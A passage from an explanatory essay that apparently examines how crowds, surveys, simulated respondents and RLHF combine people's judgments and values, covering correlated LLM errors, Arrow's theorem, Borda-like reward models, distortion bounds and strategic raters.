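n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. For a thousand estimates with a correlation of 0.1, that is 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten. Adding more estimates of the same kind hardly helps, since the result can never exceed 1/r, which is ten here. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand estimates are worth two. Anyone who wants a better answer should therefore look for people whose errors have different causes before looking for more people.

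Whether LLMs make different mistakes matters because a government could consult hundreds of them in an afternoon. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 LLMs and more possible answers per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Pooling the answers of more accurate models may therefore help less than their individual scores suggest.

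Random picking is a lenient baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figures, because good models would agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 LLMs rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Their regression implies a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies. By the formula above, 20 such models would be equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. That estimate is probably too low, because Kim and colleagues measured error against human ratings, and any quirk in those ratings would look like an error that all the models shared.

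They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked an LLM at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had instead chosen its interviewees independently and at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were no doubt unsuitable, but when one model underrates an applicant, the next firm's model may make the same mistake.

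LLMs may also resemble each other when they answer questions that have no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 LLMs 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They then scored how similar the answers were, using software that converts texts into lists of numbers. Unrelated texts score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

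The effect is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Answers that expressed different ideas still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity. When 15 newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried, and changing the instructions produced more variety.

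Neither team collected human answers for comparison. Wenger and Kenett did in 2025 and, according to Kim and colleagues, found that LLMs' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. For questions of value, this similarity could matter more than shared mistakes, because if every AI adviser proposes the same few options, people may never get to vote on the others.

It is less clear whether AI also makes people more alike. Jiang and colleagues raise the worry but did not test it, and other researchers' experiments have had mixed results. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that writers who could take story ideas from an LLM wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more similar to one another. But in an experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, people who saw many AI-generated ideas before thinking of their own produced a more varied set. Both experiments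 concerned creative work. A 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues came closer to studying people's views. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from an AI assistant slanted to one side, and their own opinions moved toward that side. This shows how opinions could converge, but a single session with a deliberately biased assistant can't show that they are converging. If convergence raised the correlation between people's judgments from 0.1 to 0.2, a thousand judgments would be worth about five independent ones instead of ten.

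### What is the crowd supposed to be right about?

Both the jury theorem and the diversity identity compare a crowd's answer with the correct one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correct answer cannot depend on who takes part, how they discuss the question or how the votes are counted. If the majority's choice were correct by definition, there would be nothing to prove. This condition easily holds for the number of hospitals that will flood in 2040, but it may not hold for whether humanity should prefer Plan A to Plan C.

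If one of the plans really is best, the jury theorem applies to values as well as facts, but nobody can check whether the voters are competent. Forecasters build up a record, but nobody publishes the right answers to moral questions, so a person who is usually wrong about them has no way to find out and reverse her judgments. People are also likely to share moral errors, since they learn their values from the same families, schools and religions. Most of the men who voted in ancient Athens took slavery for granted, and an assembly ten times as large, drawn from the same group, would have done so too. The people they enslaved might have judged differently but had no vote. This example supports Landemore's case for including everyone much more than it supports trust in large numbers.

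When there is no correct answer, a vote by a million people still measures what people want more precisely than a vote by a hundred, and it may be the fairest way to decide. But the size of the majority is no longer evidence that the winning plan is better. Both error terms in the diversity identity lose their meaning, leaving only the variance, which measures how far apart people are. Voting then has to be justified by its fairness, and Arrow's theorem shows that fairness has mathematical limits too.

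There may also be several acceptable answers. The philosophers Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the jury theorem to more than two options. In their version, voters can be right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the correct option than any one of the others. But there must still be a single correct option. Suppose that Plans A and C are both acceptable and Plan B is not. Each voter has a 60% chance of choosing an acceptable plan, divided equally between A and C. In a large electorate, A and C then get about 30% each, and B wins with about 40%, even though most people voted for an acceptable plan. Asking separately whether each plan is acceptable would avoid this, and a competent crowd could reliably reject B. If it then preferred A to C by 52% to 48%, that would settle the choice without showing that A was better.

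Epistemic democrats, who defend democracy partly because they expect it to make good decisions, reply that it takes less for a question to have a correct answer than their critics think. The standard of correctness could be one that a society has constructed for itself rather than a universal moral truth, as long as it exists before the vote. Whether there is a correct answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of Britain's 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union. Asking voters whether they preferred to stay would have invited a preference, while asking whether membership was better for the country would have invited a judgment that could be true or false. The ballot asked what the country "should" do, which could mean either.

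Their reply works for many public decisions. "Which plan would keep warming below two degrees at the lowest cost?" has a correct answer, and a good crowd might find it. But a standard can settle a conflict between values only if it ranks them. If a treaty commits its members to ending poverty and to protecting ecosystems without ranking the two, it doesn't determine a correct answer when voters have to choose between them.

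Another reply is that the correct answer may be a fact about the group itself: what most of its members really prefer. People can be mistaken about their own preferences. For example, they might support Plan C without realising how much they would resent a global authority. Under plausible conditions, large groups are good at identifying what the majority truly prefers. That doesn't show that the majority is right to prefer it, and people who lose the vote learn only that they are in the minority. But there is at least a fact about what people prefer, and data could help to establish it.

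## Can data reveal what people around the world value?

Researchers now collect evidence about people's preferences in dozens of countries at once. They infer values from what people do, say, pick or write, because values can't be observed directly. Most of the evidence is of four kinds.

| Evidence | What researchers observe | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | purchases, clicks, movements | people prefer what they chose to the alternatives |
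| Surveys | answers to fixed questions | people hold the values they express |
| Ratings of AI answers | which of several answers people pick | which values people want an AI system to reflect |
| Text | interviews, letters, online posts | what people care about, and why |

### What behaviour reveals

Economists infer preferences from choices, and AI researchers often do the same. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual formula, which allows for mistakes. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to

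e^(β × U)

where U is how much she values the option and β is how reliably she picks what she values. If β is zero, she chooses at random. As β grows, she almost always takes the best option.

Suppose a farmer hires a pump every week and picks diesel over solar 73% of the time. The formula implies that β times the difference in value between the pumps is 1. She may like diesel slightly better and choose carefully, or like it much better and choose carelessly, because the data determine only the product. β could also be negative, which would mean that she prefers solar but usually picks diesel by mistake. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a general preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out such interpretations, so researchers have to add assumptions about how people make mistakes.

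The farmer may also choose diesel out of habit, or because she can't afford the deposit on a solar pump. Families whose phone records show them staying in a district that floods may love the place or lack the money to leave. Purchases also give more weight to the rich. Someone who earns $100,000 and pays $1,000 to avoid smoke gives up the same share of her income as someone who earns $1,000 and pays $10, but the first person's spending counts as a hundred times as much demand for clean air.

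Manipulation can distort click data. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many designers of recommendation systems assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding. But the company that counts the clicks also decides what people see, so it may be partly measuring its own influence.

### Asking people directly

A survey can ask the farmer which pump she would choose if both cost the same. Her answer may still reflect her circumstances, because people who have lived with deprivation sometimes come to expect and want less, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were generally more deprived. A government that took these answers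 at face value would have sent its doctors to the less deprived group.

Survey results also depend on who answers. In 2016, researchers at MIT launched the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare if its brakes failed. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old, though this last preference was weaker in a cluster of largely Asian countries. But the visitors had found the site themselves and were disproportionately young, male and educated.

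The Integrated Values Survey, which merges the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, has a far better sample. It covers 156,658 people in 92 countries, and interviewers usually question at least 1,200 people in each, face to face. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model to predict which of five countries a person came from, using their survey answers. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so the answers differ systematically between countries.

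Even this kind of survey misses much of the world at any one time. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) divides humanity into groups by country, gender and age, and calculates how much of a sample matches the world's mix of those groups. The average wave of the World Values Survey, with about 57,600 people in some 40 countries, scored only 20%, mainly because it left out many countries.

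Global Dialogues, run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), scored 34%. Every two months, CIP surveys about 1,000 people online in 50 to 70 countries, mostly about AI. Even a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 would score only 79%, because there are more groups than people in the sample. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but only about 34% trust the companies that build the chatbots.

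Hadfield (of CIP) and Konya found that rural people are badly underrepresented in the sample, which CIP calls representative. Researchers can correct for this by giving rural answers more weight. If rural people make up 40% of a population and 4% of a sample, each rural answer counts ten times, including any careless or untypical ones. After weighting by country, gender and age, an average wave of 1,075 people was as informative as a random sample of about 189. After weighting by country and urban or rural residence, it was as informative as a random sample of 96.

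The correction also assumes that rural people who are online think like those who are offline, which is doubtful on questions about AI. In an update on its Democratic Inputs to AI grants, OpenAI reported that some teams found online recruits more optimistic about AI, and that most teams struggled to recruit people with poor access to technology. The 58% figure may therefore overestimate the share of humanity that trusts chatbots more than politicians.

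### Ratings and interviews

Companies collect a newer kind of evidence about people's values when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that human raters prefer, or that a second model predicts they would prefer. For a long time, most raters came from Western, English-speaking countries. In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 LLMs and rated the answers. Agarwal and colleagues point out that over 65% of the participants were white and over 40% came from Britain or the United States.

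Even a more varied group of raters could have chosen only among the answers they saw. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a chatbot to draw on their faith, while others would want secular comfort. If every answer shown is secular, the ratings can't reveal who wanted a religious one.

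To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India several answers to everyday requests, chosen to range from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. People in every country varied widely in what they preferred. Then 21 LLMs answered the same requests in English, and nearly all their answers leaned secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences. A set of four ordinary answers included a traditional one 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked a model for four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

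The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons collected with this method from the same five countries. Its options are much better than PRISM's, but it leaves out most of the world, including all of Africa.

In text, people can raise matters nobody asked them about. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the company's chatbot, Claude, interviewed 80,508 of its users in December 2025, in 159 countries and 70 languages. Many first said they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what that would make possible, some said they really wanted more time with their families, which a survey with a box marked "productivity" would have missed.

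Claude also sorted the answers into categories, so any bias in how it understands people could affect both the interviews and the results. Everyone interviewed already used Claude. Nearly half of the interviews came from North America and Western Europe, while roughly 2.5% came from sub-Saharan Africa, where about 15% of humanity lives.

### Simulated respondents

Interviews are slow and some people are hard to reach, so researchers have tried using LLMs to simulate survey respondents, a method called silicon sampling. They write a profile, such as a 40-year-old Malay woman with a secondary education who lives in Singapore, and instruct an LLM to answer a survey question as that person. They repeat this for a whole population of profiles and compare the results with a real survey.

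The best results come from studies of Americans. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites one in which researchers gave LLMs a two-hour interview with each person the models were to imitate. The models were 85% as accurate at predicting people's survey answers as the people were at repeating them later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the models would predict 68% correctly. In another study, GPT-4's predictions of the average effects in 70 experiments had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured effects, but the study didn't test predictions of individual answers.

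A simulation can match a country's average opinion while getting individual people's opinions wrong. Suppose half the women and half the men in a country support Plan C. If every simulated woman supports it and every simulated man opposes it, the national total is right, but half the individual answers are wrong and the results show a divide between the sexes that doesn't exist. The titles of *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) and *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) describe errors of this kind. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites a benchmark in which LLMs overestimated how well identity predicts people's attitudes. According to *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), samples simulated with the older model GPT-3.5 exaggerated hostility between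 American parties and races about sevenfold.

The errors are often worse for minorities and outside the West. In a Singaporean test cited in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), accuracy was much lower for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys, and found that their LLM's default answers most resembled those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that LLMs asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers typical of Catholic Europe. Naming a country moved the answers only part of the way toward those of its people, and the LLMs' answers varied much less than real people's.

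Starting from real people's answers may help. Agarwal and colleagues had LLMs use survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries to write roughly 500,000 comparisons, each between a response that fitted a person's answers and one that didn't. Training a model on one country's comparisons brought it closer to that country's profile in a separate study of managers, with up to 27.7% less error than strong alternatives. Judges in India, Brazil and Japan also found the trained model's responses more typical of their countries. But the 2,000 people never saw the comparisons made on their behalf, and the recruitment platform had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe for a similar check there.

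Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, describes plans to test simulated people against answers from Global Dialogues. This test makes sense for groups that Global Dialogues reaches. The whole method is limited, however, because there may be no real answers to compare with the simulated ones for a village without internet access, where a simulation would be most useful.

### Are preferences the right thing to measure?

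Even an accurate record of everyone's preferences might be a poor record of their values. The farmer might prefer Plan B because it keeps diesel cheap, then switch to Plan A after learning that diesel smoke is making her daughter's asthma worse. She valued her daughter's health all along, and she corrected her preference to reflect that value once she knew the facts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue on these grounds that preferences are the wrong foundation for aligning AI. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, often while they are deciding. Giving each option a single score leaves out those reasons. It also requires people to be able to compare any two options, which they may not be if some values have no common measure. The criticism applies to much of the field. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on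 aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied on preferences instead.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes how much can be lost when people's values are turned into data. Participants in a project on inclusive public spaces proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of AI-generated images on these criteria, and the researchers used majority votes to turn the comparisons into training data. Many judgments were neutral. A neutral judgment might mean that one square felt safer and the other more welcoming, but a training method that requires a winner can't use that information.

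One remedy is to collect people's reasons as well. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank chatbot answers to contested questions, then rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the chatbot to explain the Islamic context. In a second study, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons. So the stated reasons predicted the crowd's preferences fairly well, but any one person's only weakly.

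Defenders of preferences can reply that preferences are at least observable, and that relying on them respects people's own judgment. A researcher who claims to know the farmer's values better than she does may be substituting his own. The economist John Harsanyi made respect for preferences a basic principle of his ethics, holding that what is good for a person ultimately depends on what she wants.

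But Harsanyi meant what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned with the greatest care. We can observe her actual preferences, but they may rest on a mistake. Her corrected preferences deserve more respect, but nobody can observe them, so someone has to estimate them. It's probably best to give people the relevant facts, ask for their reasons and let them revise their own answers. This leaves the correction to the people whose values are at stake, though it makes the data much more expensive to collect.

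### From what people value to what should be done

Suppose someone had a perfect map of opinion, with every living person's informed ranking of the three climate plans and their reasons for it. The map would be very useful for choosing a plan. It might show that most opponents of Plan C object to control by one government and would accept the cooling if several governments shared control. It would also show how much dependence on a global authority troubles people, which matters for ranking the plans on freedom. And it would help predict whether a plan could last, since Plan C would need support for generations.

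A map of people's preferences would not show that humanity should adopt the most popular plan. Suppose 70% of people prefer Plan B because the worst of the flooding would happen to somebody else. The map would record their preference accurately, but would give the people facing the floods no reason to think the plan just. To conclude that we should adopt Plan B, we need a further premise, such as that the majority should decide. Polling people about that premise wouldn't establish it, because the result would only matter to those who already thought that polls should decide.

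Organisations that consult the public already rely on such premises. OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, then adopted some of the resulting changes, deferred others and set some aside "based on principle or feasibility". Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score on the public's criteria isn't always better, because the criteria may conflict with principles such as intellectual freedom. These principles may be good, but the company has to justify them with reasons that don't come from the poll.

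Anyone drawing the map must also decide whose opinions count, and how much. Hadfield and Konya give every living person equal weight, and acknowledge that this is a moral choice. They suggest that a survey on adapting to climate change might reasonably give more weight to the countries most at risk. Either way, people not yet born have no opinions to record, though they would live with the results of any plan the longest.

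A democrat can accept all this and still want public opinion to decide, because a vote can be fair even when the majority is wrong. But she then needs a fair rule for turning billions of different rankings into one choice.

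## Can everyone's rankings be combined into one fair ranking?

The obvious rule, comparing the plans two at a time and letting the majority decide, can fail even when every voter is consistent. Suppose the world divides into three equal blocs. Each cares equally about two of the three values in the climate example and ranks the plans by adding up their places on those two. The bloc that cares about ecosystems and freedom ranks the plans A, B, C. The poverty and freedom bloc ranks them B, C, A, and the poverty and ecosystems bloc ranks them C, A, B.

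Two blocs out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever plan humanity adopts, two-thirds of people would prefer the same alternative. Condorcet described cycles like this in the same book as his jury theorem. In such a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C faces A first, C wins and then loses to B.

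### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He considered every possible rule that takes each person's ranking of the options and produces a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains the conditions he thought a reasonable rule should meet:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every combination of coherent individual rankings.
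- **Social ordering:** the result ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

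With two options, majority voting meets all five conditions. Arrow proved that no rule can meet them all when a finite group of two or more people ranks three or more options.

The proof shows that power has to concentrate. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. By weak Pareto, humanity as a whole is decisive. Any decisive group with more than one member can be split into two parts. The rule has to work for all rankings, including the case where the first part ranks the plans A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C.

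It must also put A somewhere. If A is above C, the first part has prevailed over everyone else, because only its members prefer A to C. If A is not above C, then A must be below B, and the second part has prevailed, because only its members prefer B to A. By independence, whichever part prevailed would do so on that pair wherever people ranked the third plan, and a similar argument extends its power to every other pair, so this smaller group is decisive too. Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person, a dictator.

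Amartya Sen found a related conflict in 1970. *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators* explains that the Pareto condition is inconsistent with letting each person decide even one personal matter. In Sen's example, two people have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would like to read it, but would like it even more if the prude had to. If each man decides for himself whether to read the book, only the second man reads it, although both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

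### Ways out and their prices

Each way out of Arrow's theorem drops one of his conditions or uses information he excluded. The most important excluded information is how strongly people feel. Suppose each bloc scores the plans from 0 to 10:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Bloc 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Bloc 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 15 |

The rankings are the same as before, but adding up the scores makes Plan B the clear winner, largely because Bloc 1 hardly minds getting it instead of Plan A.

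In 1955, John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) summarises his theorem. If a society's preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and the society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then its preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

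The theorem doesn't supply the weights. If we double Bloc 3's scores, C wins with 25 points, ahead of A with 22 and B with 19. Doubling wouldn't change any choice Bloc 3 makes, even between gambles, so its behaviour can't show which scores are right. Asking people how they feel helps only if they use the scale in the same way, and the widowers of Calcutta suggest that they may not. Someone therefore has to judge how much one person's gain counts against another's. That is an ethical judgment, but an ordinary one, which a doctor makes whenever she decides which of two patients needs a painkiller more.

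Sen pointed out that such judgments can be useful without being exact. We can conclude that the people of Rome were worse off on the whole when the city burned without knowing exactly how to weigh Nero's pleasure against everyone else's suffering, because any reasonable weighting leads to the same conclusion. Sen therefore proposed partial rankings, which put one option above another only if it does better under every weighting within a reasonable range.

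Suppose people agree only that Bloc 3's scores should count for between 0.8 and 1.3 times as much as the other blocs'. Plan B comes first throughout this range, so they can choose it, even though A and C change places at 1.25. But if the range runs from half to double, no plan stays ahead of any other throughout, so the partial ranking doesn't help them choose. Without scores, partial rankings help much less. John Weymark showed in 1984 that letting a rule leave options unranked, while keeping Arrow's other conditions, only replaces the risk of a dictator with an oligarchy. This is a group that decides when its members agree and in which each member has a veto.

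Another solution works when people's preferences follow a certain pattern. Suppose they are choosing between a carbon tax of $20, $50 or $100 a tonne. Each person has a favourite, and likes a higher tax less the further it is above that favourite and a lower tax less the further it is below. In 1948, Duncan Black showed that when preferences have this single-peaked shape, majority voting by an odd number of people never produces a cycle. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which is the middle one when everyone's favourites are lined up from lowest to highest.

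The three blocs' rankings aren't single-peaked, and Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, invites readers to check that no way of lining up the options would make them so. Nobody with single-peaked preferences puts the middle of three options last, but each plan comes last for one of the blocs, so none of them can be the middle one. Black's escape therefore works for disputes about how much of one thing to have, but may fail when the options differ in several ways at once.

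People could also use a maximal lottery, which gives each option a probability of winning, chosen so that no other lottery beats it. One lottery beats another if, when we draw an option from each, more people on average prefer its option than prefer the other's. If one option beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. In the blocs' cycle, each plan gets one-third. According to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), this is the only rule that meets the main conditions of Arrow's theorem once they are adapted to lotteries.

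A chatbot that answers a million people can reflect their disagreement by giving each of three answers a third of the time. But humanity shares one climate, so it can draw only one plan, and two-thirds of people would still prefer a particular other plan. When there is no cycle, a maximal lottery also gives a 51% majority everything it wants, however much the other 49% stand to lose.

### The voting rule inside a chatbot

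Companies that train chatbots on many people's ratings are already combining rankings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that these training methods act as voting rules even when the designers mean to stay neutral.

In standard RLHF, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns a score for each answer. Putting these scores in place of β × U in the formula for the farmer's choice of pump gives the predicted probability that a rater picks each answer. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that the resulting scores put the answers in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

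*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that ranking answers by a reward model's scores produces the Borda ranking, which orders answers by how often they win. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score. When the model fits the comparisons as well as possible, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the answers it might face, equals its actual win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

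Maura-Rivero and colleagues use an example about favourite colours that also works for the climate plans. Two people care only about ecosystems and rank the plans A, C, B. Three care only about freedom from a global authority and rank them B, A, C. Plan A gets two points from each of the first two people and one from each of the others, for a total of 7. Plan B gets 6 and Plan C gets 2. Plan A wins, although three of the five people put B first.

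If we remove Plan C, B beats A by three votes to two. Everyone prefers A to C, yet including C changes the winner, which violates Arrow's independence condition. A's win with C included is not obviously unfair, because A is everyone's first or second choice while two people put B last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours broadly acceptable options, and report the standard complaint that it therefore favours bland answers over distinctive ones. The better choice between A and B depends on how strongly the five people feel, which we can't tell from their rankings.

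Small technical decisions can change the result. Many developers replace conflicting ratings of the same pair with the majority's verdict before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, as in another old voting rule, the Copeland rule. Plan B wins both of its votes and comes first, so engineers who meant only to clean the data would have reversed the decision.

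The result also depends on which answers are compared. A and C are next to each other in everyone's ranking, as two versions of one answer might be. If C were a clumsier paraphrase of A, including it would be enough to make A win. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could easily happen. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates, but then somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

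Real reward models compute every score from the same parameters, so they can't adjust each score independently. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can lead a simple reward model to score an answer above one that every rater prefers. Their proof doesn't show how often this happens, but it can never happen under the Borda count.

### How much welfare is lost?

Since comparisons leave out how strongly people feel, a rule based on them may choose an option that is worse for people on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much worse it can be, using a measure called distortion. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any choice could have produced to the average utility that the method produces. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average utility,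 and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of it.

They assume that every user values each answer somewhere between 0 and 1, and that the number of users grows without limit. As in the farmer's choice of pump, users are more likely to pick the answer they value more, and β measures how reliably they do so. If each user compares only one pair of answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

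(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

When β is 1, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time, and the formula gives 1.08. When β is 5, she picks it 99% of the time, but the formula gives about 2.5.

More reliable choices lead to worse results because unreliable choices contain information about how much people care. Someone who slightly prefers an answer picks it about half the time, while someone who strongly prefers it picks it more often, so strong preferences have more effect on the totals. If everyone always picked the answer they valued more, a slight preference would count as much as a strong one.

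The next table compares the methods when β is large. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, which greatly affects RLHF. Nash learning from human feedback is a newer method that trains a model toward a maximal lottery.

| | Distortion without the limit | Distortion with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest that any method can guarantee | about β/2 | about β/2 |
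| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | at least about β, at most a multiple of β² | can grow exponentially with β, or have no upper bound |

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab worked on both this paper and the original. The team studied RLHF with a cap on the scores and found that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those the original model tends to give. In a typical case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B measures the mismatch. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one set as in the other, B is at most about 3. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

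This reply suggests that the choice of comparisons matters more than the choice between RLHF and its alternatives. But "decent" still means a worst-case loss that grows with β. All these bounds also depend on the assumption that a score of 1 means the same for everybody. They measure how closely a method approaches Harsanyi's sum, so they can't show that the sum is the right goal.

Better data can reduce the loss. According to Halpern and colleagues, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can, under suitable conditions, reveal a population's whole mix of preferences. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

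Another remedy is to give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this using people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst, and a method that could vary its choice by group reduced this to 1.08. Groups can drink different coffees, but this remedy can't be applied to the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which everyone shares.

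### Voters who lie

So far, we have assumed that people report their preferences honestly. In the five-person example, they may have a good reason not to. If two of Plan B's three supporters pretend to prefer C to A, the Borda scores become 5 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C, and B wins.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who know that their feedback will influence the finished model and may lie to get the one they want. It assumes that each rater's true score for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. The paper shows that existing methods for learning from raters who disagree can be manipulated. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can destroy almost all the benefit to the others by exaggerating her view of a feature that nobody, including her, really cares about.

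Removing the incentive to lie has serious drawbacks. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible winners, any voting rule that never rewards lying and leaves nothing to chance must let the same voter decide every time. Building on such results, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a fully lie-proof training method with k raters achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, or 1% with 100 raters. Picking a rater at random and following her preferences also removes the incentive to lie, as Wojtowicz and colleagues confirm for their model, but a lone extremist among 100 raters would then have a 1% chance of deciding for everyone.

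Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a less demanding remedy. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives each feature, takes the median weight, and allows for error by assuming the least favourable values within a margin. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If three raters give a feature weights of 2, 3 and 4, and the third claims 100 instead, the median is still 3. The incentive to lie shrinks as each rater compares more answers, and average welfare approaches its maximum as the number of raters and the number of comparisons both grow.

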